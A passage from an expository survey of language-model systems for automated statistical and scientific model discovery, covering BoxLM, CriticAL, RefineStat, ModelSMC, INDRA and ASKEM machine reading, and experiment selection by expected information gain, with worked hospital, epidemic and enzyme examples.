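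That narrow range assumes the program is right. A *posterior predictive check* tests this by drawing values of $p$ from the posterior, simulating deaths at all twelve hospitals for each value, and comparing the simulated datasets with the real one. The simulations give about 16 deaths at hospital 8, give or take four, but the real number was 31. For a test that covers every hospital, we can use

$$T=\sum_i\frac{(r_i-n_i\bar p)^2}{n_i\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

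where $\bar p$ is the overall death rate in the dataset. $T$ averages about 11 in the simulations and is 38.6 in the real data, a value that fewer than one simulation in a thousand reaches. The hospitals therefore differ by more than chance would explain.

The choice of statistic matters because the check uses the same data as the fit. The total number of deaths, for example, would never reveal what is wrong with this program. The simulated totals centre on 209, close to the real 208, because $p$ was fitted to match that total.

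### Marginal likelihood and held-out scores

One way to compare programs is by *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a program gives to the data after averaging over its prior:

$$p(D\mid m)=\int p(D\mid\theta,m)\,p(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $m$ the program and $\theta$ its unknown parameters. The log marginal likelihood of the one-rate program is −48.5. Another program could give every hospital its own unrelated rate, each with a uniform prior. This program can fit every hospital's death rate exactly, but its prior gives equal probability to every number of deaths from 0 to $n$, so its log marginal likelihood is −62.7. The data are more than a million times as probable under the one-rate program.

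This comparison depends heavily on the priors. If both programs limit death rates to between 0 and 20 percent, the scores become −46.9 for the program with one rate and −43.5 for the program with twelve. This reverses the ranking, although the estimated death rates barely change.

A *held-out score* measures prediction instead. Leave-one-out scoring fits the program to eleven hospitals and records the log probability it gives to the twelfth, then repeats this for each hospital and sums the results. The one-rate program scores −46.7, of which hospital 8 alone contributes −9.4. A better program lets the hospitals' rates vary around a common average and estimates from the data how much they vary. One such program scored −38.03 in Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, which makes the held-out data nearly 6,000 times as probable as under the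 one-rate program.

### A language model as modeller and critic

A language model wrote that program. In Li, Fox and Goodman's system, BoxLM, GPT-4 receives a dataset as text or a plot, and a description of its columns. It notes patterns in the data, states its hypotheses, and then writes several programs. PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming, fits them and estimates their leave-one-out scores. GPT-4 then receives a second prompt with the best programs, their scores, and the means and variances of their predictions, and writes a criticism of the programs. The next round's prompt includes this criticism and the best programs.

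The main test used four real datasets for which experts had already written programs. To check whether GPT-4 was only recalling published answers, Li and colleagues also simulated a new version of each dataset and removed the labels that revealed its subject. Higher scores are better:

| Dataset | Expert, real data | BoxLM, real data | Expert, simulated without labels | BoxLM, simulated without labels |
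|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching at eight schools | −30.70 | −30.42 | −18.09 | −16.36 |
| Age and length of dugongs | 22.52 | 23.40 | 50.04 | 55.24 |
| Heart surgery | −40.29 | −38.03 | −39.80 | −63.72 |
| Peregrine falcon counts | −142.19 | −173.11 | −130.48 | −136.39 |

BoxLM matched the experts in nine of twelve cases, counting a third version that used simulated data with labels. The standard was lenient, since a difference counted only if it exceeded four standard errors. Even so, this was a strong result for a 2024 language model, and the success on simulated data suggests that recall doesn't fully explain it. One failure occurred when the surgery data had no labels, and BoxLM used another column to predict deaths instead of treating the rows as separate hospitals.

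Context made BoxLM's results worse on the falcon data. Given labels identifying the numbers as animal counts, BoxLM chose logistic growth, a textbook curve that rises and levels off, but the real population had first declined. On the simulated falcon data, it scored −179.06 with labels; without them, it used a polynomial and scored −136.39.

Priors can carry over from similar problems in the same way. Li and colleagues didn't measure this, but the hospital data show that copied priors do most harm where data are scarce. Suppose a language model reuses a prior from a safer operation, centred on a 1 percent death rate and given as much weight as data from 200 operations. The estimated death rate for all twelve hospitals together falls only from 7.4 to 7.0 percent. For hospital 1 on its own, which had 47 operations and no deaths, the estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.8 percent.

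A third test used simulated populations of predators and prey. Li and colleagues changed one detail of the textbook equations, the power to which predator numbers are raised in the predators' growth term. BoxLM's revised equations predicted unseen data better than the textbook equations and two neural-network baselines. But one representative program added a limit on prey numbers, a limit on how much each predator eats, and a crowding effect among predators. None of these was in the equations used for the simulation, so BoxLM improved the predictions without finding the change.

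### Keeping test data out of the prompt

BoxLM's leave-one-out scores aren't fully independent tests. The scoring leaves out each observation when fitting the program, but GPT-4 saw that observation when writing the program. For the dugongs, BoxLM based its prior for the animals' final length on the lengths in the dataset. In a more extreme case, a modeller could look at the hospital data and write a program that fixes hospital 8's death rate at 14.4 percent. That hospital's contribution to the score would improve from −9.4 to −2.6, even though the program would contain no new knowledge about surgery.

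The remedy is to set test data aside before showing the language model anything. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) did this in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* when they tested ERA, a Google system. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the system appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. ERA can work on any scientific software whose quality can be scored numerically. A language model repeatedly rewrites the code, and a tree search decides which versions to develop further.

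One task was to combine measurements of gene activity from different laboratories. ERA improved its programs on one dataset, and the researchers tested them on six others with 1.7 million cells in total. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. In another test, ERA chose forecasting models for COVID-19 hospital admissions using the previous six weeks and then predicted the weeks that followed. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Aygün and colleagues ran this test after the season had ended, so any later corrections to the admissions data would have given ERA an advantage over teams that forecast live.

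A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* noted that five of the six tasks in the original submission were predictive modelling, and that users still have to design the score. This limits what ERA's results imply for world models. A program can forecast admissions accurately without representing how infection spreads, and such a program may fail when a government closes schools.

### Testing a criticism before acting on it

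A language model that criticises programs can also invent faults. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on the floor and the local uranium concentration, but the dataset also contained irrelevant columns for county and soil. The starting program left out the floor. An ordinary language-model critic gave such general advice that the revised programs often included every column.

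CriticAL requires each criticism to take the form of a test statistic, written as a Python function. For radon, one function might calculate the difference between the average levels in basements and on first floors. The system computes the statistic on the real data and on $m$ datasets simulated from the fitted program, and then calculates a p-value:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of simulations with } T_{\text{simulated}}\ge T_{\text{real}}}{m}$$

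A small p-value means that the program rarely produces a result as extreme as the real one. Testing many criticisms raises the risk of a false alarm. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71 percent even if the program is perfect. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

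In the radon experiment, five of CriticAL's twenty criticisms passed a threshold of 1 percent. Four correctly identified the missing floor, and the fifth identified the wrong range of predicted values but not its cause.

To measure false alarms, the researchers paired simulated datasets with either the correct model or one with a known fault, such as a normal distribution for data with more extreme values than it predicts. They used six kinds of pair, with 20 datasets each and 24 proposed tests per dataset. The false-positive rate closely followed the chosen threshold, so a 5 percent threshold flagged roughly 5 percent of the correct models. At every false-positive rate, CriticAL found more of the real faults than standard checks of the mean and variance did. The sample is small, but the result supports using the p-value as a filter.

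The criticisms also helped with revision. On real datasets, a language model that received them improved on the original expert-written program by more than two standard errors in 82 percent of cases. However, the filter can't help with a fault that is never tested. CriticAL's language model sees the program and the column descriptions but not the data or predictions, and in one case it missed that a program could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

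### Programs that run but haven't converged

CriticAL's p-values rely on the simulations coming from the true posterior. Most programs have no formula for the posterior, so PyMC uses a sampler that moves step by step through the possible parameter values and visits the more probable ones more often. If the sampler stops too early or gets stuck, PyMC still returns samples, but from the wrong distribution.

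The usual safeguard is to start several *chains*, or independent runs, from different places and check that they agree. A statistic called $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1. Successive draws in a chain are correlated, so the *effective sample size* estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision. *Divergences* are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation breaks down.

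RefineStat, Kanda and colleagues' system, uses these diagnostics to direct a small language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It first checks each statement as the model writes it. If a statement uses a distribution that doesn't exist, an outdated parameter name or a negative variance, RefineStat discards it and has the model write another. At one typical setting, 50 percent of programs ran with these checks, compared with 21 percent when only Python's grammar was enforced and 11 percent with neither.

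RefineStat then fits the program and applies seven checks, including that $\hat R$ is at most 1.05, that the effective sample size is at least 400 in the centre of the distribution, and that there are no divergences. If too many checks fail, the language model rewrites the likelihood, and later the prior. RefineStat returns the program with the best leave-one-out score among those that pass at least five checks.

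Kanda and colleagues give an example of why the order matters. On a dataset of simulated counts, Llama 3 without RefineStat wrote a program that scored −21.61, better than the expert's −26.53. But its $\hat R$ was 4.13, and its thousands of draws carried about as much information as four independent ones, so the score was meaningless. A search that ranked programs only by score would have kept it. However, allowing two failed checks weakens the protection. On the eight-schools data, one version of RefineStat accepted programs with an average of 102 divergences.

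A converged sampler can also fit a poor model very precisely. With the small DeepSeek model that Kanda and colleagues used for their comparison with BoxLM, RefineStat's programs for the surgery data typically passed all seven checks, but their average score was −46.51. That is almost exactly the score of the one-rate program, which suggests that RefineStat often wrote a model with a single death rate or something equivalent. Such a program would have failed the predictive check on $T$, but RefineStat doesn't include predictive checks.

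On the falcon data, RefineStat scored −114.29, far above BoxLM's −173.11. The two papers give different scores for the expert's program, −112.60 and −142.19, so they may have used different data or scoring methods. On the dugongs, RefineStat scored 8.35, compared with 22.43 for the expert's program.

### Weighting a population of programs

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModelSMC, which keeps a population of programs and is designed to estimate how probable each one is, whereas BoxLM and RefineStat each look for one good program. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program $m$ given the data is proportional to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability. The prior is implicit and depends on how likely the language model is to write the program without seeing the data.

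The method adapts *sequential Monte Carlo*, a standard technique for approximating a distribution with weighted samples. In each round, ModelSMC duplicates programs with high weights and drops those with low ones if a few programs hold most of the weight. It leaves some of the resulting programs unchanged and has a language model revise the others, using their history and feedback on their fit. It then simulates each new program and gives it the weight

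$$w(m)\propto\prod_{j}\int p(\theta)\,p(x_j\mid m,\theta,c_j)\,d\theta$$

where $x_j$ is an observation and $c_j$ describes the conditions under which it was made. Simulators rarely provide a formula for the likelihood, so a neural network estimates it from simulated runs.

The integral is inside the product, so the rule treats each observation as having its own parameter values. This suits recordings from ten different neurons, but it would be wrong for the one-rate hospital program, which assumes that $p$ is the same everywhere. That program's score would be −62.7, the same as for the program with twelve unrelated rates, instead of −48.5.

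Wahl and colleagues first tested ModelSMC without a language model, on 20 fixed candidates, and the true one came to dominate the population. They then removed the part of a published kidney model that controls the hormone aldosterone, and gave ModelSMC measurements taken at five times on each of four diets. ModelSMC put nearly all the weight on mechanisms close to the one they had removed. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may have been trained on the published version, so this is better evidence that the method can repair a known model than that it can discover a new one.

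In the third experiment, ModelSMC added ion channels to a standard model of a nerve cell, using ten real recordings. The M-type current, a slow potassium current, ranked first in nine of ten runs. Several combinations of it with other currents fitted about equally well, and this ambiguity was visible in the weighted population.

Keeping a population of programs didn't help ModelSMC find better individual ones. A stripped-down version that kept revising its latest program had a better median likelihood on all three main tasks, including a simulated epidemic, though Wahl and colleagues describe the results as comparable. The case for ModelSMC therefore depends on how far its weights can be trusted as probabilities.

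One problem is that the language model sees feedback based on the data before it proposes a program, and the data then determine the weight as well. An exact method would correct for this by multiplying each weight by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the proposal under the prior}}{\text{probability of the proposal given the feedback}}$$

ModelSMC leaves this factor out because no one can calculate it for a language model. Suppose two programs have the same prior probability and fit the data equally well, but the feedback leads the language model to write the first four times as often as the second. The first should get half of their combined weight, but without the factor it gets 80 percent.

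The weights also compare only programs that the language model has proposed. Suppose it had written two equally probable programs for the hospitals, one with a single rate and one with twelve unrelated rates, both with uniform priors on the rates. The ordinary marginal likelihood would give the single-rate program more than 99.9999 percent of the posterior probability, even though the predictive check rejects it. Wahl and colleagues acknowledge that, even with unlimited computing, the method can only find the right probabilities among programs the language model can propose. A predictive check can reveal that every candidate is poor, but someone still has to propose a better one. A later section discusses that step and the choice of new experiments.

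## INDRA and ASKEM: turning scientific papers into executable models

When every candidate program fits badly, someone has to find the missing mechanism, and in biology another researcher has often already published it. But papers describe mechanisms in prose, which a computer can't simulate. *Machine reading* software converts these descriptions into structured records, which other software assembles into a model. INDRA (Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler), from Harvard Medical School, does this for the chemistry of cells. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported it through its Big Mechanism programme. A later DARPA programme, ASKEM, applied machine reading to models of epidemics and space weather.

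### From a sentence to a rate equation

In *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017) follow the sentence "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at threonine 185 and tyrosine 187" through to a simulation. MEK1 and ERK2 are proteins that relay growth signals inside a cell. MEK1 activates ERK2 by phosphorylating it (attaching phosphate groups) at these two positions.

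A language-processing program called TRIPS first finds the names in the sentence and matches them to database entries, a step called *grounding*. Biologists often have several names for one protein, so TRIPS links "MEK1" to its official gene name, MAP2K1, and "ERK2" to MAPK1. It then works out from the grammar which protein acts on which. INDRA compares the result with a set of templates and fills in one record, called a *Statement*, for each position. In simplified form:

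```
Phosphorylation(MAP2K1, MAPK1, threonine, 185)
Phosphorylation(MAP2K1, MAPK1, tyrosine, 187)
```

INDRA leaves blank whatever the source doesn't specify. To turn a Statement into equations, the user has to choose an *assembly policy*, which supplies the missing chemistry. The simplest policy treats phosphorylation as a single reaction. If $E$ is the concentration of MEK1, $S$ that of unphosphorylated ERK2 and $P$ that of phosphorylated ERK2, then

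$$\frac{dP}{dt}=k\,E\,S$$

In this equation, doubling the ERK2 always doubles the rate. Real enzymes can't keep up indefinitely, because each molecule is busy while it holds its target. The two-step policy therefore adds the bound pair, with concentration $C$:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k_f\,E\,S-(k_r+k_c)\,C,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=k_c\,C$$

| Policy | Reaction rules | Free parameters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
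| One step, simple rate | 1 | 1 | any limit on the enzyme's speed |
| One step, Michaelis–Menten rate | 1 | 2 | the bound pair as a separate quantity |
| Two steps | 2 | 3 | ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate |
| ATP-dependent | 3 | 5 | an enzyme that stays bound to its product |

The right policy depends on the intervention. Many cancer drugs block an enzyme by taking ATP's place, and the two-step policy can't represent that competition. However, a more detailed policy adds parameters that the available data may not determine.

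The sentence contains no rates either, so INDRA fills in defaults: $k_f$ is $10^6$ per molar per second, $k_r$ is 0.1 per second and $k_c$ is 100 per second. Once binding has settled down, each MEK1 molecule phosphorylates

$$\frac{k_c\,S}{S+(k_r+k_c)/k_f}$$

molecules of ERK2 per second. With one micromolar of ERK2, that is about one per second, and doubling the ERK2 almost doubles it. If the true $k_c$ were 1 per second, the rate would be about half as high, and doubling the ERK2 would raise it by only 35 percent.

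The sentence also omits the type of cell, the amount of each protein, and the fact that MEK1 itself has to be activated first. It doesn't mention any process that removes the phosphate either, so a model built from it alone ends with all the ERK2 phosphorylated. Haggerty and Purvis (2017), in *Natural language processing*, point out more generally that biologists may accept a phrase like "MEK activates ERK" as true even though it isn't obvious what the phrase predicts.

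### What a diagram of p53 left out

Gyori and colleagues first tested INDRA on p53, a protein that helps cells respond to damaged DNA. A review by Purvis and Galit Lahav explained why p53 activity comes in pulses when both strands of the DNA break but stays high when only one does. Gyori's team wrote a short sentence for each arrow in the review's diagram, and INDRA turned the sentences into differential equations.

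Neither model behaved as the review described. The diagram omitted the reactions that switch off two of the proteins, probably for clarity, since Lahav's group had included them in earlier equations. Adding them fixed the model for single-strand breaks, but the other model still didn't pulse. It needed a delay, so the researchers added one with a sentence saying that ATM, a protein that detects the damage, activates itself.

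In a more detailed version, the wording of that sentence decided the result. "ATM phosphorylates itself" produced no pulses with any of the parameter values they tried, whereas "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule" did. If $A$ is the amount of inactive ATM and $A^*$ the amount of active ATM, the two sentences correspond to

$$\frac{dA^*}{dt}=kA\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dA^*}{dt}=kAA^*$$

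In the second equation, active ATM speeds up its own production. Experiments had already shown that ATM molecules phosphorylate one another. A reading program that recorded both sentences as "ATM self-phosphorylation" would lose the difference between them.

Running the model exposed gaps that a reader of the diagram could easily miss. But the researchers noticed them because they knew how p53 behaves, and they added mechanisms until the model reproduced that behavior. A missing sentence would be much harder to notice in a model of something nobody had measured.

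### Drug resistance in melanoma

The second test concerned melanomas with a mutation called V600E in the protein BRAF. The mutant BRAF constantly activates MEK, which activates ERK and makes the cells multiply. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutant BRAF, but in cell experiments ERK activity partly recovers within two days. Gyori and colleagues wrote three versions of a model to find out which mechanisms could explain the recovery.

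| Version | Mechanism added | Sentences | Differential equations | ERK activity after the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | standard pathway only | 14 | 99 | falls and stays low |
| 1.1 | ERK inhibits SOS, a protein earlier in the pathway | 16 | 275 | falls and stays low |
| 1.2 | the drug binds paired BRAF less tightly than single BRAF | 18 | 353 | falls, then recovers to about 30% of its maximum |

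The number of equations grows quickly because every possible combination of bound proteins needs its own. To keep the simulation manageable, the researchers specified that ERK can't phosphorylate SOS while bound to another protein, DUSP6, although nobody knew whether this was true. The assumption is easier to see in the English text than in hundreds of equations.

The databases INDRA searched didn't contain the whole mechanism for version 1.1. They recorded that ERK phosphorylates SOS and that ERK inactivates SOS, but not that the phosphorylation causes the inactivation. A person had to look up the cited paper, which described how phosphorylation interferes with SOS's binding to a partner protein.

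Version 1.2 reproduces the main experimental finding, so its explanation is plausible. Gyori and colleagues didn't formally fit the models to data, and they caution that they haven't rigorously shown the last version to be the best. That version also has more parameters than the first, which makes a match easier.

### Reading half a million papers

People wrote the sentences for these models in simple English. Research papers are much harder for programs to read, as Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) found in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*. They applied six reading programs to 567,507 articles, about two-thirds of them abstracts only. The programs produced 5.9 million Statements, and databases supplied another 0.7 million. Filtering and merging reduced these to about 900,000 distinct Statements.

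Much of the filtering dealt with names. "ER" can mean oestrogen receptor, endoplasmic reticulum or emergency room, so INDRA uses the surrounding text to choose. It discarded the 38 percent of Statements in which it couldn't identify every participant. It then merged exact duplicates and linked general claims to more specific ones. For example, it linked "MEK phosphorylates ERK" to "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2".

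To measure accuracy, two of the researchers compared a sample of Statements with the original papers. The table shows the percentage that were correct, with the number checked in brackets. A *mention* is one passage from which a program extracted the Statement.

| Reading program | Statements with one mention | Statements with ten mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparser | 36% (25) | 90% (21) |
| Reach | 48% (119) | 83% (24) |
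| MedScan | 66% (96) | 68% (19) |
| TRIPS | 79% (199) | 90% (10) |
| RLIMS-P | 80% (109) | 100% (25) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because RLIMS-P extracts only phosphorylation and TRIPS read only a selection of abstracts. The first column matters more for the corpus as a whole, because 63 percent of the Statements had only one sentence or database entry as evidence. These programs predate today's large language models, so the figures don't indicate how well current systems would do.

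INDRA uses results like these to calculate a *belief score*, an estimate of the probability that a Statement is correct. For $n$ mentions from one program, the score is

$$(1-e_{\text{syst}})\,(1-e_{\text{rand}}^{\,n})$$

Here $e_{\text{rand}}$ is the chance of a random slip in a single mention, and $e_{\text{syst}}$ is the chance of a systematic mistake that affects every mention. Setting $e_{\text{rand}}$ to 0.34 and $e_{\text{syst}}$ to 0.27 matches the Reach data well. The score is then 48 percent for one mention, 65 percent for two and 70 percent for three, and it levels off at 73 percent. Among the sampled Statements with four to ten Reach mentions, 73 percent were correct.

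One of Sparser's systematic mistakes involved the proteins MAOA and MAOB. It processed ten papers that reported a statistical association and extracted from each the claim that the two proteins bind to each other, because it interpreted "association" as physical contact.

Agreement between different programs is better evidence. If two programs each had a systematic error rate of 27 percent and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 7 percent of the time. INDRA's formula assumes this independence, but the researchers found that the programs shared some errors. Four programs incorrectly matched a protein nicknamed TPP1 to the gene officially called TPP1. Three recorded direct phosphorylation as occurring when the text reported that none had been found.

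The sample check measured precision, the share of extracted claims that are correct. Recall, the share of claims in the papers that a program finds, is harder to measure because someone would have to read every paper in full. Recall was probably low, since 81 percent of the Statements were each found by only one program.

Even so, Bachman and colleagues estimated that the collection contained at least 28,600 correct interactions between human proteins that were missing from BioGRID, a large database compiled by experts. They expected about six in seven of the missing interactions with belief scores above 0.9 to be correct. A curator can check such a list efficiently, but an error left in a simulator would affect every result that depends on it. The researchers write that building a dynamic simulation from these Statements still generally requires manual work, partly because papers often omit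 the rates of reverse reactions.

INDRA doesn't resolve contradictions automatically. When one paper reports that protein A activates B and another reports that A inhibits B, INDRA can keep both Statements. Bachman and colleagues suggest using the cell type to decide between them, or building several models that preserve the disagreement.

### ASKEM and epidemic models

Epidemic models pose a different reading problem, because the authors have usually written the equations already. The simplest standard model divides the population into shares that are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

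$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad\frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

A paper may give these equations in one place and their parameters in another. It may also report only the *basic reproduction number*, $\beta/\gamma$, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose a program correctly extracts a value of 2.5. If people are infectious for four days on average, early cases double every 1.8 days, but if they are infectious for ten days, cases double every 4.6 days. A hospital therefore can't predict how soon it will run out of beds from the extracted number alone.

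Papers may also describe only part of a model. In *Automatically Extracting and Annotating Models From Scientific Publications and Code*, Markakis, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that a model's code may not exist, and that early in the COVID-19 pandemic governments based major decisions on old, undocumented code. ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling) set out to extract models from both papers and code. It followed a smaller programme in which, according to DARPA (2021), the company Galois adapted national epidemic models to local conditions. Planners could then compare the models' estimates of demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

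ASKEM's main interface is Terarium, a workbench described in DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*. A user uploads a paper, and the software extracts the model, its parameter values and any simulated policies, such as vaccination. The user can then edit the model, divide the population by age or place, fit the model to data and compare interventions.

A component called Funman checks candidate models for violations of common-sense rules and for physically impossible predictions. For the three equations above, one such rule might be that the shares always add up to one. If a program missed the term $-\gamma I$ when reading the second equation, the resulting model would break this rule, because people would recover without leaving the infected group. A model with the wrong infectious period would still pass, because its shares would add up to one.

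One of the programme's test exercises, *Evaluation Scenario 3*, fitted an infection rate and a recovery rate to artificial data generated with known values. Both fitted rates were within a thousandth of a percent of those values. The exercise then used real American data from 2021. The artificial test shows that the fitting software works, but it doesn't test whether a reading program can extract the right model from a paper.

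Science (2025) reported that ASKEM's tools could help researchers build epidemic models "in days instead of weeks". Neither Terarium's documentation nor DARPA's programme page, *ASKEM*, compares the tools' results with those of human modellers, so the quality of the models is less clear than the potential time savings.

### Language models as readers

Large language models can handle many sentences that don't fit INDRA's templates. In 2023, *Automatic Generation of SBML Kinetic Models from Natural Language Texts Using GPT* introduced KinModGPT, which converts written descriptions of reactions into a standard model format. On the article's four test problems, INDRA produced no model for two, gave the wrong starting concentration for a third, and included only one rate equation in a model of HIV. But these texts described complete models, so the task was closer to translation than to piecing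 together a mechanism from several papers.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) later tested language models on the papers themselves, scoring their answers to a standard list of questions about epidemic models. Scores ranged from 79 to 89 for whether the code was available, but only from 54 to 71 for what the authors said about evaluating their model. The second question can require judgement, because authors may describe a comparison with data without calling it an evaluation. It also matters more than most others on the list to someone deciding whether to reuse a model.

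*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) also has AI systems extract parameters and descriptions of models. Its instructions limit the systems to models that represent how infection spreads, excluding purely statistical forecasts. For each model, the systems record features such as its structure, assumptions and interventions, and can leave some fields empty. These records would help a researcher find a suitable model, but they don't contain enough detail to run one.

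*EpidemIQs* (2025) goes further, using a team of language-model agents to carry out a whole epidemic study. The literature-search agent must report that it can't answer if the papers lack enough information, a safeguard similar to INDRA's blank fields. It can use at most five papers per query, so it may miss disagreements among experts.

One way to test an extracted model is to run it and compare its output with the graphs in the original paper. This would catch extraction errors such as a dropped term or a misread rate, but not errors in the original model.

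### Correct readings of wrong claims

When Bachman and colleagues checked accuracy, they counted a Statement as correct if a paper really made the claim. A high belief score therefore doesn't mean the claim is true. They acknowledge that many scientific studies are unreliable and leave this problem to future work.

*Publication bias*, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results, can make the problem worse. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 possible interactions, of which 100 are real. Their experiments detect 80 percent of the real ones and wrongly report 5 percent of the others, producing 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If journals publish only these positive results, 36 percent of the published interactions are false, and a program that reads every paper perfectly would still extract the false ones. Later experiments that failed to find those interactions would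 correct the record only if someone published them and the program read them properly.

Retractions are easier to deal with, in principle. INDRA stores the source of every mention, so a user can remove those that come from a retracted paper. But other articles may have repeated the finding, and their sentences will still count as support. Ten reviews that cite the same experiment likewise produce ten mentions without adding new evidence.

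Reading programs can also extract a correlation as a mechanism, as Sparser did with MAOA and MAOB, and sometimes the error is already in the paper. Suppose a study finds more infections in towns where more people wore masks, and the reason is that people put on masks when cases rose. If the paper states that masks increased transmission, a program that reads it accurately will extract a causal link in the wrong direction, and a simulator containing that link would predict fewer infections if masks were banned.

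Even a true claim may hold only under certain conditions. Bachman and colleagues found papers showing that mutant BRAF increases the activity of the MITF gene, while normal BRAF in pigment cells reduces it. INDRA can record which form of BRAF a paper studied. Without that detail, a model of healthy pigment cells could show BRAF increasing MITF activity instead of reducing it.

Numbers can be just as hard to transfer. Suppose a paper correctly reports an infection rate $\beta$ of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate $\gamma$ of 0.25 per day for one city. In the three-equation model, an outbreak eventually infects about 80 percent of that city's population. If people in a second city have 40 percent fewer contacts, $\beta$ falls to 0.3 and the outbreak infects about 31 percent. A modeller who used the first city's rate for the second would overestimate total infections by a factor of about 2.5,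 even if the reading program extracted every number correctly.

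## The Model Discovery Agent: choosing experiments that separate rival models

When researchers disagree about a mechanism, or nobody has studied it under the right conditions, a modeller has to run an experiment. Experiments take time and money, so it helps to choose one for which the rival models predict different results. *Expected information gain* measures how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right, and some recent systems approximate it to decide what to measure next.

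### What an experiment is worth

Suppose a modeller has two candidate models of the water tank with its valve fully open and considers them equally probable. The outflow in litres a minute is $50+50h$ in one model and $100\sqrt{h}$ in the other, where $h$ is the depth in metres. The modeller has a crude flow meter, with a typical error of nine litres a minute.

At a depth of one metre, both models predict 100 litres a minute, so a reading there can't distinguish them. At ten centimetres, the straight-line model predicts 55 and the square-root model predicts 32. If the modeller notes only whether the reading is above or below 43, about halfway between the two predictions, the result will indicate the correct model about 90 percent of the time.

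*Entropy* measures the modeller's uncertainty before and after the reading. For models with probabilities $p_m$, it is

$$H=-\sum_m p_m\log_2 p_m$$

Two equally probable models give an entropy of 1 bit. After a low reading, Bayes' rule raises the square root's probability to 90 percent, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A high reading does the same for the straight line. The measurement at ten centimetres therefore has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, and the one at a metre has a gain of zero. In general, for an experiment $d$ with result $y$,

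$$\text{EIG}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(m)-H(m\mid y,d)\right]$$

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, apply the same definition to unknown parameters and estimate it by simulation. For the tank, their approach amounts to drawing one of the two models, simulating a reading from it, and averaging

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid m,d)}{p(y\mid d)}$$

over many draws. The denominator is the probability of the reading averaged over both models. At ten centimetres the logarithm is 0.85 nine times out of ten and −2.32 otherwise, which again averages 0.53.

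An unpredictable result isn't necessarily informative. At one metre the meter might show 90 or 110, but that uncertainty comes from the meter, not from the models. The information gain also depends on what the modeller already believes. If the modeller starts out 99 percent sure of the square-root model, the measurement at ten centimetres is expected to yield only 0.025 bits, so there seems little reason to make it, even if that confidence is misplaced.

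### Asking for new models when predictions fail

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes MDA, a system built around this principle. MDA keeps a pool of candidate models written as explicit equations. Ordinary numerical software fits their constants and weights each candidate by its marginal likelihood or by BIC, an approximation that takes less computation. BIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

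MDA then looks for the experiment on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, giving more influence to candidates with higher weights. It uses this disagreement as a proxy for expected information gain, which often takes too much computation to calculate exactly. If there is a short list of possible experiments, MDA scores all of them. If the inputs can take any value, it uses an optimiser to search for the best combination.

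When the result arrives, MDA compares it with its best model's prediction. If the error is small, MDA only updates the models' weights. If the error is too large, MDA prompts a language model for new candidate models, supplying the data, some background and, where available, the current pool and its errors. MDA then fits the new candidates, weights them with the rest of the pool and drops the weakest. The language model only proposes candidates and doesn't fit constants, choose experiments or make predictions.

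This step matters when no model in the pool is true, which statisticians call the *M-open* case. Reweighting the existing candidates can't help then. With the two hospital programs, for example, nearly all the probability could go to one that a predictive check rejects.

Murphy gives the example of a simulated enzyme whose speed depends on temperature and on an inhibitor. MDA had cut its pool from 14 candidate laws to six by the eighth experiment. At the fifteenth, the fit was still inadequate, so MDA replaced three of the old laws with three newly proposed ones. One of the new laws soon became the leading candidate, and the error on held-out data dropped sharply.

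The check is weaker the second time, after MDA adds new models, because it tests them on a result it has already used to fit them. The language model can also set the allowed range of each parameter after seeing the data. Under marginal likelihood, halving a range around the best value can double a model's score without any new evidence. Murphy acknowledges this problem and describes the weights as approximate, not as calibrated probabilities.

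### Enzymes, diabetes patients and neurons

Murphy tested MDA on three kinds of system, all of them simulated.

| Test | Hidden systems | Experiments supplied + chosen | What MDA can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 57 worlds | 3 + 22 | seven inputs, each on a continuous scale |
| Diabetes | 30 virtual patients | 2 + 4 | 48 combinations of meal and insulin dose |
| Neurons | 6 neurons | 2 + 8 | 90 patterns of electric current |

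In every test, two of the baselines used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to predict results directly from the data without writing down a model. One received MDA's experiments, and the other chose its own.

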